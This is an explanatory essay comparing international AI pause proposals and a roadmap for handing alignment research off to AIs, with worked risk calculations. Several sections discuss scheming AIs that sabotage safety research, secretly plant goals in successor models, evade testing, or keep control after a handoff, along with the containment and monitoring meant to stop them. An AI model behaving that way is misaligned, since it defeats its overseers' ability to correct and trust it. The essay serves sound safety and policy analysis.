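Plan A is a scenario that begins in the late 2020s, when an American president decides that the country can't control AI while racing China. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) says China might accept a deal because its leaders would have similar fears about AI and because China, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. Alexander co-wrote the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and wrote some of Plan A.

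hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describes the order of events. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models, probably by restricting chips to inference. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", which requires companies to publish how they train their models. Conversations with customers stay private.

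Meanwhile, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Alexander reports the project's estimate that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and manufacturers' sales records would lead to many of the rest. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

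AI companies would keep building more capable models, but only up to a limit that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. Alexander says people would then spend about ten years using these AIs to solve alignment. But he also expects people to hand some powers to AIs around 2040, which would leave only about five years for this work. His ten-year figure is closer to the length of the whole slowdown.

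Billions of expert-level AIs would work on alignment during this time, while others did most white-collar jobs and cured diseases. Because the AIs might not be trustworthy, people would keep them in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades, and have AIs from other companies and countries watch them. Alexander says none of this would hold a superintelligence, which is why the ceiling has to stay in place.

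### Who does the research, and who ends the pause?

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| AI available during the pause | Existing models, small new ones and approved exceptions | Models up to a rising ceiling, which stops at the level of top human experts |
| Who does the alignment research? | People, who could use existing models | People at first, then mostly AIs |
| Research on more capable AI | Banned | Allowed within limits, and published |
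| Expected length | Possibly decades | About ten years, or longer if alignment is still unsolved |
| What ends it? | The United States and China agree to lift the limits | People become very confident that the AIs are aligned |

Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble to count on AIs to do the alignment research. Early AIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and AIs that could solve it would be more dangerous to build. It may also be impossible to align the early AIs or to get useful work out of them safely. The agreement would still let researchers use existing models as assistants. On the rough estimates for supervised assistance, they might finish the work in 2.5 to 12.5 years, well within a pause of several decades.

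Plan A doesn't allow that much time, so it needs AIs to do most of the work. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that human researchers alone probably couldn't solve the problem in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve it in a few years.

People couldn't check most of that work. Alexander speaks of tens of billions of researcher-years. If a million people spent five years checking research, each person would have to check at least 2,000 years of AI work per year. So AIs would have to do nearly all the checking too, and people would be deferring to them well before 2040. The guarded data centres would limit what a scheming AI could do directly, but it could still corrupt the research.

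Plan A therefore still ends with people deferring to AIs, which would have the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and then with superintelligence. The MIRI agreement doesn't permanently rule out superintelligence either, but it leaves open how much of the research people would eventually give to AIs.

The two plans also differ in what happens when governments disagree. If the United States thought a new alignment method was good enough and China didn't, the MIRI agreement would keep the limits in place, because decisions need the consent of both. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would make all computing visible to one another but has no decision procedures. This gap is serious because the plan depends on the two countries repeatedly agreeing how high the ceiling should be.

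### Could a country cheat?

Governments could probably verify what happens in the data centres they know about. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that this appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort and install special monitoring hardware.

Untraced chips are a bigger problem. Plan A might fail to trace 1.5% of a country's chips, or 15,000 for every million H100s it owned. Running together, those 15,000 would reach the MIRI agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 hours. But they would be difficult to hide in one place. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. So a cheating government would have to spread its chips over many small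 sites, which would make training harder and involve more people who might talk.

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. That is barely enough time for Plan A, and too little for a pause of several decades. The figure also depends on how good the hidden project's algorithms are. Under Plan A, the project could freely read everyone else's research, whereas the MIRI agreement tries to prevent that research.

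Under the MIRI agreement, a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the approval of every member of the Executive Council, which at first would be just the United States and China. The formal procedure is therefore weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence, because either could block an inspection on its own territory. Refusing would look suspicious, though, and both countries would still have their spies and satellites.

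### Better algorithms and AI researchers

Even a pause with perfect control of chips would get harder to maintain as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. After a little over four years, a week of training on the original 16 would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now. A single discovery could also make dangerous models possible sooner, with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress in algorithms.

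This is why they want to ban research as well as large training runs. Even an imperfect ban could help. If it slowed the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.3 times, the same hundredfold improvement would take more than 17 years instead of four. But, like a cap on research computing, a ban could also restrict useful safety work. Officials would have to decide which alignment research to allow, since the pause is largely meant to give that research more time.

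Plan A is less strict. Alexander says there are some easy ways to slow algorithmic progress, but that stopping it completely could require measures that look authoritarian, or a general economic slowdown. He instead accepts that an agreement can last only until people can train dangerous AI on the sort of computer a university owns, which he expects within a few decades.

Preventing new training also doesn't stop existing models from doing AI research if they're capable of it. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing AIs didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, but that if AIs could substantially automate AI research, an agreement would have to control inference too. METR estimates that AI has since begun to speed up research at Anthropic substantially, so an agreement signed now would probably need these more intrusive controls from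 the start. Inspectors would have to tell whether a model was helping an ordinary programmer or inventing a better training method, and slowing the connections between chips wouldn't help them do that.

Dickens (2026) argues for stopping sooner in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. People who prefer to wait say that AI isn't catastrophically dangerous before it reaches human level, and that human-level AI would help with safety research. Katja Grace, whose case for an early pause Dickens recommends, points out that nobody can stop at exactly the right moment, because AI would keep advancing while a pause was being put into effect. Inference would also be harder to monitor under a later pause, because Plan A would have to keep billions of AIs as good as the best human researchers from doing AI research, whereas a pause now would have to restrict existing models.

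### What if the agreement collapsed?

Alexander considers the collapse of a pause agreement the biggest risk of going too slowly. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. An agreement with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years, but only a 40% chance of lasting thirty. The risk of collapse therefore weakens the case for a longer pause.

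If a pause failed, the race that followed could also be faster than the one before. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that countries might by then have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, that would make progress about 3 to 8 times as fast, even if research labour stayed the same. Research labour would grow too, because the AIs doing research run on the same chips.

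Plan A proposes making the growth in computing power reversible. If the deal broke down, the chips built since it began would be destroyed. Each country might hold a switch that disabled the other's new chips. Or America could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. Either arrangement would discourage quitting. But it would also give a country that feared its rival was about to cheat a reason to strike first, so a false alarm could end the agreement.

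The MIRI agreement would allow limits on how many AI chips the world makes each year. Scher and colleagues also considered eliminating the chips and the factories that make them. A country that quit the agreement might then need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They decided against eliminating them because they think monitoring can work and don't want to give up the benefits of existing AI. That decision looks worse if the agreement is likely to fail.

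Even if a pause collapsed, researchers would keep what they had learned about alignment, and governments would know more about one another's chips. A failed pause is worse than no pause only if the faster race afterwards does more harm than the extra knowledge does good. Ten years of serious alignment research might well do enough good to outweigh that harm, but six months might not.

### Who would have the power?

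Either plan would give the American and Chinese governments great power over everyone else. Under the MIRI agreement, countries that didn't join couldn't buy AI chips and could face military action if they seemed to be developing superintelligence. Under Plan A, other countries would join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In return, they would get access to AI and a share of the wealth.

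Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence, with hardly any public oversight. As a further safeguard, companies in several countries would reach about the same level under Plan A and publish their methods, so no company could quietly gain a decisive lead or build hidden loyalties into its models.

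Some critics say that tracking chips would create a global surveillance state. Alexander disagrees in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He has a good case on chips, because American nuclear power plants already have full-time government inspectors, and inspecting data centres would rarely mean entering anyone's home. Monitoring researchers is more troubling. The MIRI agreement would let officials question scientists about their work and punish them for banned research, and a government could turn those powers against its critics more easily than it could chip tracking.

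### The cost of waiting

During a pause, people would keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts current deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and asks when people alive today should want it to be built.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, they could stay as healthy as a 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. If building it now has a probability x of killing everyone, their life expectancy goes up when

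**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the huge gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

That model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. A pause would delay it instead, so Bostrom also considers how fast safety research reduces the risk. He finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Launching early can be better if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the risk is soon low enough. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to general AI that can do most of what people can, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

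In a simple version of the calculation, suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting then cuts the risk by 4 percentage points. Suppose also that people have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, to match Bostrom's 40-year life expectancy. A fortieth of them would then die during that year and miss an 80% chance of a very long life, a loss of about 2 points. The first year of waiting is clearly worthwhile, but the benefit shrinks each year while the loss stays about the same, so after about three years it is better to launch than to keep waiting.

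But assuming that 1 in 40 people die a year is too high for a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population because most deaths come late in life. With the real rate, the best delay in this example rises from three years to eight or nine, which is close to the length of Plan A but still far short of several decades.

Some of the benefits could come before superintelligence. Alexander hopes that Plan A's expert-level AIs would cure cancer by 2035, and the MIRI agreement allows AI for medical research. If people lived longer during the pause, fewer would die during each year of delay. Bostrom's calculation also counts only people who are alive now. Somebody who cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction, as Bostrom argued in 2003. Häggström, who expects the race to superintelligence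 to endanger his own life, calls the accelerationist position he finds in the paper abhorrent.

### Would the field ever restart?

A temporary pause might also become permanent without anyone deciding it should. Governments have restricted human cloning and gene editing of embryos for years, and it isn't clear when, if ever, they will stop. Limits on superintelligence might also last indefinitely. Under the MIRI agreement, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place, and one suggested condition for lifting them is expert consensus about alignment. Carlsmith worries that experts would still disagree even after far more research, so that consensus might never come.

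Grace thinks that a successful pause would make another one much more likely, since people would have seen that it could be done. She was responding to some people's worry that a pause now would use up the political support needed for a more important one later. If she is right, governments would also have less reason to keep a pause in place forever. They could let AI advance a little, see what happened, and stop again if the results were bad, and Plan A's rising ceiling is a version of this approach.

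Countries would also face more pressure to resume AI development than they did to resume human cloning. A country that gave up cloning lost very little, but one that gave up superintelligence would forgo enormous wealth and military power without knowing whether its rival was doing the same. A pause therefore seems more likely to collapse early than to become permanent. A permanent ban would be a mistake only if people could have built superintelligence safely.

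### How likely is a pause?

Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that its plan, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if it does, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. Together, these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe.

Kokotajlo thinks AIs are more likely than not to escape human control if the race continues. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% without Plan A and 15% with it. A president who could sign the deal tomorrow would cut the risk by 45 percentage points, and should sign. But a company deciding whether to hand alignment research to its AIs can't assume that a pause will save it from having to choose, because a 5% to 20% chance of Plan A lowers the overall risk by only 2 to 9 percentage points.

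Politics is the main reason the odds are so low. Scher and colleagues say that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that better verification wouldn't solve this. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the United States is most likely to refuse. China would see a deal that protected America's lead as containment. The two governments might still agree if they feared losing control of AI more than they feared each other.

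There may also be too little time. In Plan A, the president decides in 2028 or 2029, and the monitoring equipment takes another year or two. But in July 2026 Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there was an even chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, and his group has since moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with measures that make each country's AI work more visible to the others. Governments could adopt these measures before they were ready to accept a pause, and would need many of them to enforce one.

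## Is handing off later different from never handing off?

In Plan A, the pause ends with people handing powers to AIs around 2040. Until then, a government planning to hand off later and one planning never to would run their AI programmes in much the same way, with people in charge and safeguards on the AIs. But the first would have to use the time to work out how to train AIs it could hand powers to, and what evidence would be enough to justify doing so. The second could skip that work, but it would need another way to make superintelligence safe, or a way to do without it permanently.

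The most detailed plan for a delayed handoff is the alignment roadmap that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2040: Plan A*. The roadmap is mostly about a less fortunate world than Plan A's. In this world, there is no treaty, and a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months. The company's leaders are willing to slow down for several months, but not to lose. Greenblatt and his co-author call the roadmap a very rough draft. They say that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan, because so short a lead can't reduce the risk much. They expect real companies to act much less reasonably.

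### The roadmap's phases

| Phase | When it starts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | People develop safety methods on models too weak to cause a catastrophe by themselves |
| Risk reduction | AI roughly triples the labour that goes into AI research | The company guards against scheming and gets as much safety work as it can from its AIs |
| Pause | AIs reach minimum handoff capability | The company stops increasing general ability and spends most of its remaining lead making the AIs fit to take over |
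| After handoff | People hand over | The AIs align their successors and deal with rivals |

The preparation phase may be nearly over. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, tripling research labour while computing stays the same makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues already credit AI with a similar speedup of 1.7 times.

During the risk reduction phase, scheming becomes a serious danger because AIs are capable enough to do real damage. The roadmap's top priority is then to stop AIs from secretly building their own goals into the next model, and its second is to stop them from sabotaging safety research.

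Minimum handoff capability is the lowest general ability at which an AI, if aligned, could take over safety research and strategy. It concerns only ability, so a scheming AI could reach it. One of the roadmap's authors gives an 80% chance that AIs at this level would speed up AI research by 5 to 100 times. The speedup would be high if AIs were especially bad at conceptual work that is hard to check, because they would then be transforming AI research long before anyone could sensibly let them run safety strategy.

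### Why pause at that point?

A company can use its lead only once, and AIs can do more safety research per month when they are more capable. Greenblatt sometimes assumes that if AI speeds up AI research by some factor, it speeds up safety research by that factor to the power of 0.6. AIs that made AI research 3 times as fast would then speed up safety research by a factor of about 1.9, and AIs that made it 15 times as fast would do so by a factor of about 5. A four-month pause would produce about 8 months' worth of ordinary safety research at the lower level and 20 at the higher one. If the company paused at the higher level, it would also be studying AIs more like those it will eventually have to trust.

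By that reasoning the company should pause even later. But AIs above minimum handoff capability are probably more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. They might not speed up safety research much either, since people would still have to understand the results before relying on them.

The argument depends on the company being able to contain its AIs until the pause begins. If its controls would fail sooner, it has a reason to stop sooner, but Greenblatt and his co-author would probably accept some risk of losing control on the way to have more time at the higher level. A company with an unusually long lead could pause at both levels. Poor security can also be a reason to slow down early, because a rival that depends on stolen work would slow down too, so the company would lose little of its lead.

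A company might reasonably go beyond minimum handoff capability before handing off if it had strong evidence that its methods prevented scheming in more capable AIs, or if it could contain those AIs and still get much more research out of them. It might also need more capable AIs for an alternative to handoff, such as brain emulation. And if its leaders refused to slow down, the company would go past the minimum whatever its safety team wanted.

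This advice is for people who are short of time. With decades available, Redwood Research's Greenblatt and Stastny would instead slow all AI development, or stop it immediately and work on options such as brain emulation. With about ten years, they would use some of the time to slow progress throughout, spend some at the highest capability level before handoff, and leave some for the AIs to use after handoff.

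### How long should the pause last?

Greenblatt and Stastny suggest a rule for when to hand off. Suppose a rival will catch up on a known date, so the company has to hand off before then. Another month of human work makes the handoff safer but leaves the AIs one month less to work. The company should keep delaying the handoff as long as another month lowers the risk of a bad handoff by more than it raises the risk that the AIs will run out of time.

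After the handoff, the AIs still need some of the lead to align their successors and deal with rivals. With no time left, even perfectly aligned AIs would have to choose between building a successor they hadn't tested and letting a reckless rival overtake them. But they may not need long. Greenblatt and Stastny's optimistic guess about well-chosen AIs assumed a lead of about a month, which at 50 times human speed gives each AI the equivalent of about four years of working time.

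To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a company has a five-month lead. Each month of human work removes a quarter of the remaining chance of a bad start, in which the AIs turn out to be scheming or not capable enough for the job.

| Months of human work before handoff | Chance of a bad start | Chance that well-chosen AIs run out of time | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4% | 42% |
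| 1 | 30% | 5% | 34% |
| 2 | 23% | 6% | 27% |
| 3 | 17% | 7% | 23% |
| 4 | 13% | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 9% | 50% | 55% |

The company should hand off after four months. The fourth month is barely worth taking, and a fifth would be a disaster because it would leave the AIs no time.

Suppose the human work is less effective, and each month removes only a twentieth of the chance of a bad start. The best time to hand off becomes three months, with a total risk of 39%. The best handoff is earlier, even though the AIs are less trustworthy, because the rule compares what a month achieves, not how safe the AIs are. If people can't do much to improve the AIs, they lose little by handing off sooner and giving the AIs more time.

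A company can't use the rule to decide whether to hand off at all, because the rule assumes the company has to. Greenblatt and Stastny treat whether to hand off as a separate judgment, and would do it only once they thought it better than continuing without a handoff. They warn that as time runs out, this could mean taking extreme risks, even handing off to AIs that are probably scheming.

In practice, nobody would know the numbers in the table. The deadline could also move, since people might use the months before a handoff to persuade a government to restrain the rival. A problem shouldn't delay a handoff much if the AIs would notice it themselves before it did serious harm, because people and AIs could then work on it together.

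After the handoff, the AIs might find a cheap method of alignment and give it to their rivals. If the method was expensive, rivals would have a reason not to use it, and the AIs would have to outpace them or hold them back. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that a handoff could also slow AI progress, perhaps within a couple of weeks. Aligned AIs would be frightened by the speed of progress, as people were, and might be better at negotiating a slowdown because other parties could inspect their code. One reader doubted the last point, since today's AIs can't interpret their own weights. Company leaders could also waste the opportunity to slow down by ordering the AIs to go as fast as possible.

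### What can waiting buy?

Extra time probably helps most with testing, which needs a lot of human judgment. Greenblatt and Stastny expect testing to be "a huge mess" if people have only a few months for it, and much easier if they have a few years.

Researchers could train a model on what scientists in a field knew before an important discovery, then see whether it made the discovery itself. They could also set it problems from safety organisations' unpublished research, because it couldn't have memorised the answers. A long trial run would be more realistic. If the AIs were going to have five months after the handoff, researchers could first give them a month on a project where mistakes would do little harm. At 50 times human speed, the AIs would do about four years of work in that month, which would show how they behaved over a period a fifth as long as the one after the handoff. But people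 could need many months or even years to judge the results properly.

Developers could also test how much their training depends on good supervision by deliberately supervising easier tasks badly and seeing how much worse the resulting model behaves. If it behaves almost as well as a model trained with good supervision, their inability to supervise the hardest tasks well is less worrying. They could also keep some kinds of test out of training, to see whether a model has learned to behave well or only to pass the tests it was trained on.

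Scheming is harder to study because a scheming AI would try to avoid being studied. Researchers can look for AIs that are scheming, or train models to act as if they were. They can also use models with a similar habit, such as one that expresses conservative opinions only when it is confident that the user is conservative. They try different ways of removing the behaviour and hope that what works will also work on a real schemer.

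A company might also catch one of its working AIs scheming. Greenblatt and his co-author would use that evidence to push for an international slowdown, but they warn that it might not convince a government and that the company might have to keep using AIs it suspected. Training the AI not to repeat the behavior could instead teach it to avoid getting caught.

None of this is likely to prove that a capable AI has no hidden goals. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its AI is scheming, and it has a set of tests that detects half of all schemers and never flags an honest AI. If the AI passes, the chance falls to 11%. Passing a second set that detects half of the remaining schemers would lower it to 6%. But if every schemer that passed the first set would also pass the second, the chance would stay at 11%, and the company might not know which case it was in.

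Greenblatt and Stastny think people are unlikely to have good reason to be very confident that a handoff would go well. They think most of the difficulty in reaching even 95% confidence is ruling out scheming.

### The dangers of going early and of going late

Waiting is valuable even if the tests don't improve, because in the meantime companies might agree to stop, a government might step in, or the reckless rival might run into trouble. Under the rule for timing a handoff, handing off to scheming AIs is equally bad whenever it happens, but a catastrophe next month would also destroy these later chances of rescue. Greenblatt and Stastny expect buying time to become easier once AIs are more capable, though they say it could become harder.

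A company can also wait until its AIs have too little time left. Suppose a rival is five months away and the company's AIs would need two months to deal with it. If the company spends four months on tests, its AIs have only one month left. It then trains a more capable model that could do the job in two weeks, but the training takes three weeks, leaving one week. The company now needs a still more capable model but has no time to build or test one. Each attempt to catch up uses more of the lead and produces an AI that is more likely to scheme.

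The company is in this trap only because its deadline is fixed. An international pause would remove the deadline for as long as the pause held, so waiting could be prudent under Plan A even if it would be dangerous in a race. The trap would also be less dangerous if larger models schemed less, which they might, because a model that learns from fewer examples could be trained on better ones. A rival that stole the model during testing would catch up sooner, which would make the trap worse.

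Greenblatt and Stastny would welcome a slowdown in capabilities that gave people more time to prepare for a handoff. They object to developers who keep building more capable AIs while putting off the preparation. They expect companies to be tempted to do this, because a handoff sounds more frightening than a more powerful model. But such a company would probably drift into a handoff instead of delaying it, with AIs that were more capable than necessary and that nobody had tested for the job.

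### When does "not yet" become "never"?

Someone who says "not yet" usually has a condition in mind, and some conditions are impossible to meet. The clearest example is proof that an AI has no hidden goals. No test could provide that without a breakthrough in understanding how models work inside, so a government that insisted on it would in effect be refusing to hand off at all. Requiring people to check everything the AIs later did would amount to much the same, since the purpose of a handoff is to get work done that people have no time to check.

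Experts might also never agree, as Carlsmith fears. Greenblatt and Stastny don't think agreement is necessary. They would probably accept AIs with judgment as good as that of several well-known safety researchers who disagree a great deal with one another. They expect experiments to settle some of the disagreements, and there would be enough AI labour to pursue several approaches at once.

A condition for handing off can sound reasonable but be impossible to meet because AI keeps changing. If a government will hand off only to a model with a three-year record of good behaviour, and developers replace their models every few months, no model will qualify unless development stops. The government could count the records of earlier models, but it would then have to judge how much they reveal about a newer and more capable one, which is the kind of judgment it wanted a long record to avoid.

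Handoff dates can also keep slipping because of who gets the blame. An official who approves a handoff that goes wrong will be held responsible, while the danger from another month's delay is much harder to see, so more testing will nearly always sound like the prudent choice.

The people in charge could guard against this by deciding in advance what evidence would be enough and what they would do if they didn't have it when their lead ran out. The standard has to be lower than certainty, because people might eventually be able to show that a handoff has a 90% chance of going well, but they will never show that it has a 100% chance. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo says that one acceptable course in an ideal world would be to hand off trust and decisions together, after getting a high degree of assurance that this was a good idea.

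Never handing off may still be the right choice. Plan A lets the pause continue until alignment is solved, so 2040 is not a deadline. If people never became confident enough to hand off, they could keep AIs at about the level of top human experts and give up on superintelligence, provided the agreement held. A company in a race can't do this alone. If it refuses ever to hand off, it must find another way out or let its rivals overtake it, which Greenblatt and his co-author think may look obviously right in hindsight.

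### Could people take control back?

*Handoff* (2026), an entry in the LessWrong wiki, says that handoffs differ in how capable the AIs are, how many decisions they make, and how reversible the handoff is. A company that let its AIs choose research projects but kept them under tight control could start choosing the projects again at any time. After a trust handoff, people would get control back only if the AIs let them.

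Well-aligned AIs might hand back control. Greenblatt and Stastny would make it part of the AIs' job to keep checking whether the handoff was going well, and to bring people back in if that would be better. The AIs might also finish a limited task, such as dealing with a dangerous rival, and return power before anyone decided what to do next. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds a stranger possibility, that the AIs might discover they are misaligned but still be honest enough to step down. Or they might notice bad values spreading among AIs and hand back control before being affected themselves.

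People would most need to reverse a handoff if the AIs were scheming, but scheming AIs would have no reason to give anything back. People would be somewhat more likely to recover from such a mistake if they had handed off to less capable AIs, but Greenblatt and Stastny don't consider this a promising hope.

Even if the AIs were willing to hand back control, people would have to be able to use it. If a rival's AIs were still advancing quickly, a company that returned to human speed would soon be overtaken. Greenblatt and Stastny think that if people had no way to slow down, AIs that were better than people at managing the handoff should try to repair it rather than stop. The AIs would therefore have to deal with the outside risks before handing back control. After several generations of AIs had designed their successors, people might also no longer understand the newest models and might have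 to go back to older ones.

People would also need to have kept their skills, and their work after a handoff might not be enough to maintain them. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* expects people to advise the AIs on subjects such as philosophy and to explain what they value. But the reader who warned about lost skills argued that reviewing a plan is poor practice for making one, and that people's reviews can sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work. A successful handoff would make this worse, because nothing would go wrong to expose the loss, and paying people to repeat the AIs' work would look like a waste of money. Some people could keep making decisions from start to finish before seeing the AIs' answers, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand. That would preserve some of the skill, but only for decisions that people could still understand.

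## How much does the risk of handoff depend on what it is compared with?

Whether people should hand off alignment research to AI depends on their alternatives as well as on test results. Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research use the term "indifference point" for the point at which a handoff becomes better than carrying on without one.

### Added risk

The added risk of a handoff is the chance of catastrophe if people make it, minus the chance of catastrophe under the baseline:

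**added risk = P(catastrophe with handoff) − P(catastrophe under the baseline)**

Catastrophe here means an AI takeover or any other disaster from which humanity would not recover. Both probabilities must cover the same period, and the same actor must be choosing between the handoff and the alternative. A negative result means the handoff makes catastrophe less likely.

Amodei thinks it is a mistake to imagine that AI has "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The definition allows for this by assigning a risk to each course of action rather than to AI itself.

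To use invented numbers, suppose a company could hand off alignment research now, with a 30% chance of catastrophe over the next ten years if it did.

| Baseline | Chance of catastrophe | Added risk of handing off now |
|---|---|---|
| People do the research while rivals race | 60% | −30 points |
| Supervised assistance in the same race | 45% | −15 points |
| Ten-year pause that holds | 10% | +20 points |

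The AIs and the evidence about them are the same in every row. Handing alignment research to the AIs halves the risk compared with leaving the research to people while the company's rivals race ahead, but triples the risk compared with a worldwide pause.

The company should compare a handoff with the safest alternative it can choose. If it could use supervised assistance, showing that a handoff is 30 points safer than research at human pace does little to justify the handoff, because supervised assistance may be safer still.

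The figures for a race depend heavily on how fast AI would advance. Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, AIs will start rapidly improving AI software on a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

Suppose that supervised assistance would carry a 75% risk if such an explosion happened and a 15% risk if it didn't. Someone who gave the explosion a 50% chance would estimate the overall risk at 45%, the figure in the table, while someone who gave it a 15% chance would estimate 24%. If a handoff carried a 30% risk either way, it would lower the risk by 15 percentage points by the first person's estimate and raise it by 6 by the second's, even though they disagree only about the speed of AI progress. Handing off is the better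 choice if the chance of an explosion is above 25%. In practice, a handoff would also be safer if AI advanced slowly, because people would have longer to prepare, but they would then have less reason to hurry.

### Trying for a pause

A pause that holds is by far the safest course in the example, but a government can only try for one, and the attempt might fail. Negotiations could use up the leading company's lead time, or the countries could sign an agreement that soon collapses and sets off a faster race.

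Suppose that a failed attempt would leave a 50% chance of catastrophe. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the risk of trying is

**10% × p + 50% × (1 − p)**

Trying carries a risk below 30% only if p, the chance of success, is more than one half. The risk is 26% if p is 60% and 34% if p is 40%.

The result depends as much on the risk that would remain after failure as on the chance of success. If failure left a 35% risk instead of 50%, a government would need only a 20% chance of success to justify the attempt. If the company could still hand off on the original terms after the talks broke down, failure would not increase the risk, and any chance of success would be enough.

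The AI Futures Project gives its Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. At those odds, trying for Plan A would be less risky than handing off only if the risk after a failed attempt were no more than 31% to 35%. But this estimate of Plan A's chances includes the possibility that nobody seriously tries, so a president who had already decided to pursue an agreement would have better odds.

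Advocates of a pause could therefore strengthen their case by making failure less damaging. For example, the company could go on testing its AIs for a possible handoff while governments negotiated, so that it would have test results to use if the talks failed. Lifland's fallback of resuming slowly if China refused a deal has a similar purpose, since the United States would meanwhile look for ways to slow China down.

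### A six-month delay

A company that can't arrange a pause might still delay its handoff by six months. Suppose the extra work would cut the chance of a misalignment catastrophe to 18%. The delay would also expose the company to six months of outside risk.

If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is the chance of avoiding one multiplied by the chance of avoiding the other, so

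**total risk = 1 − (1 − misalignment risk) × (1 − outside risk)**

With an outside risk of 10%, the total risk of delaying is 1 − 0.82 × 0.90, or 26.2%, which is 3.8 percentage points lower than the 30% risk of handing off now. With an outside risk of 20%, the total is 34.4%, which is 4.4 points higher than handing off now. The two options are equally risky when the outside risk is about 14.6%.

A fairly small change in outside risk is enough to reverse the decision about whether to delay, and the company partly controls that risk. If the company ignored outside risk, it would compare a misalignment risk of 18% with a total of 30% and conclude that the delay was an easy choice.

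When a developer holds back a powerful model, security is probably the part of the risk it can control best. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that a very powerful model held back for safety reasons might well leak or be stolen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* for The Next Web, reported that he also said "extremely unsophisticated" intruders had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thought fixing the problem would take at least months, possibly six to twelve.

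To continue the example, suppose there is a 40% chance that somebody steals the model during the delay, and a 40% chance that such a theft leads to catastrophe. That makes the outside risk 16% and the total about 31%, so the company should hand off now. If it had already spent a year on security and halved the chance of theft, the outside risk would be 8% and the total about 25%, so it should wait. By Christiano's estimate, a company that began the security work at the start of its six-month delay might not finish before the delay ended.

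### The length of the comparison

The example covers ten years, which makes the pause look safer than it is. The 10% risk given for the pause includes only what might go wrong while it lasts, such as a secret AI project or a war. When the pause ends, people will either hand off or build superintelligence in some other way, and a full estimate must add the risk of doing that.

A risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. Suppose people hand off after a ten-year pause, and their research during the pause has reduced the risk of handoff to 10%. The combined risk of the pause and the later handoff is then about 19%, well below the 30% risk of handing off immediately. The pause is worthwhile as long as the later handoff has a risk below about 22%.

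A thirty-year pause would have to reduce the risk of the later handoff much further, to less than about 5%, because people would already have faced a 26% risk by the time the pause ended. Thirty years of research might well achieve that, but if most of the progress came in the first ten years, the last twenty would add more risk than they removed.

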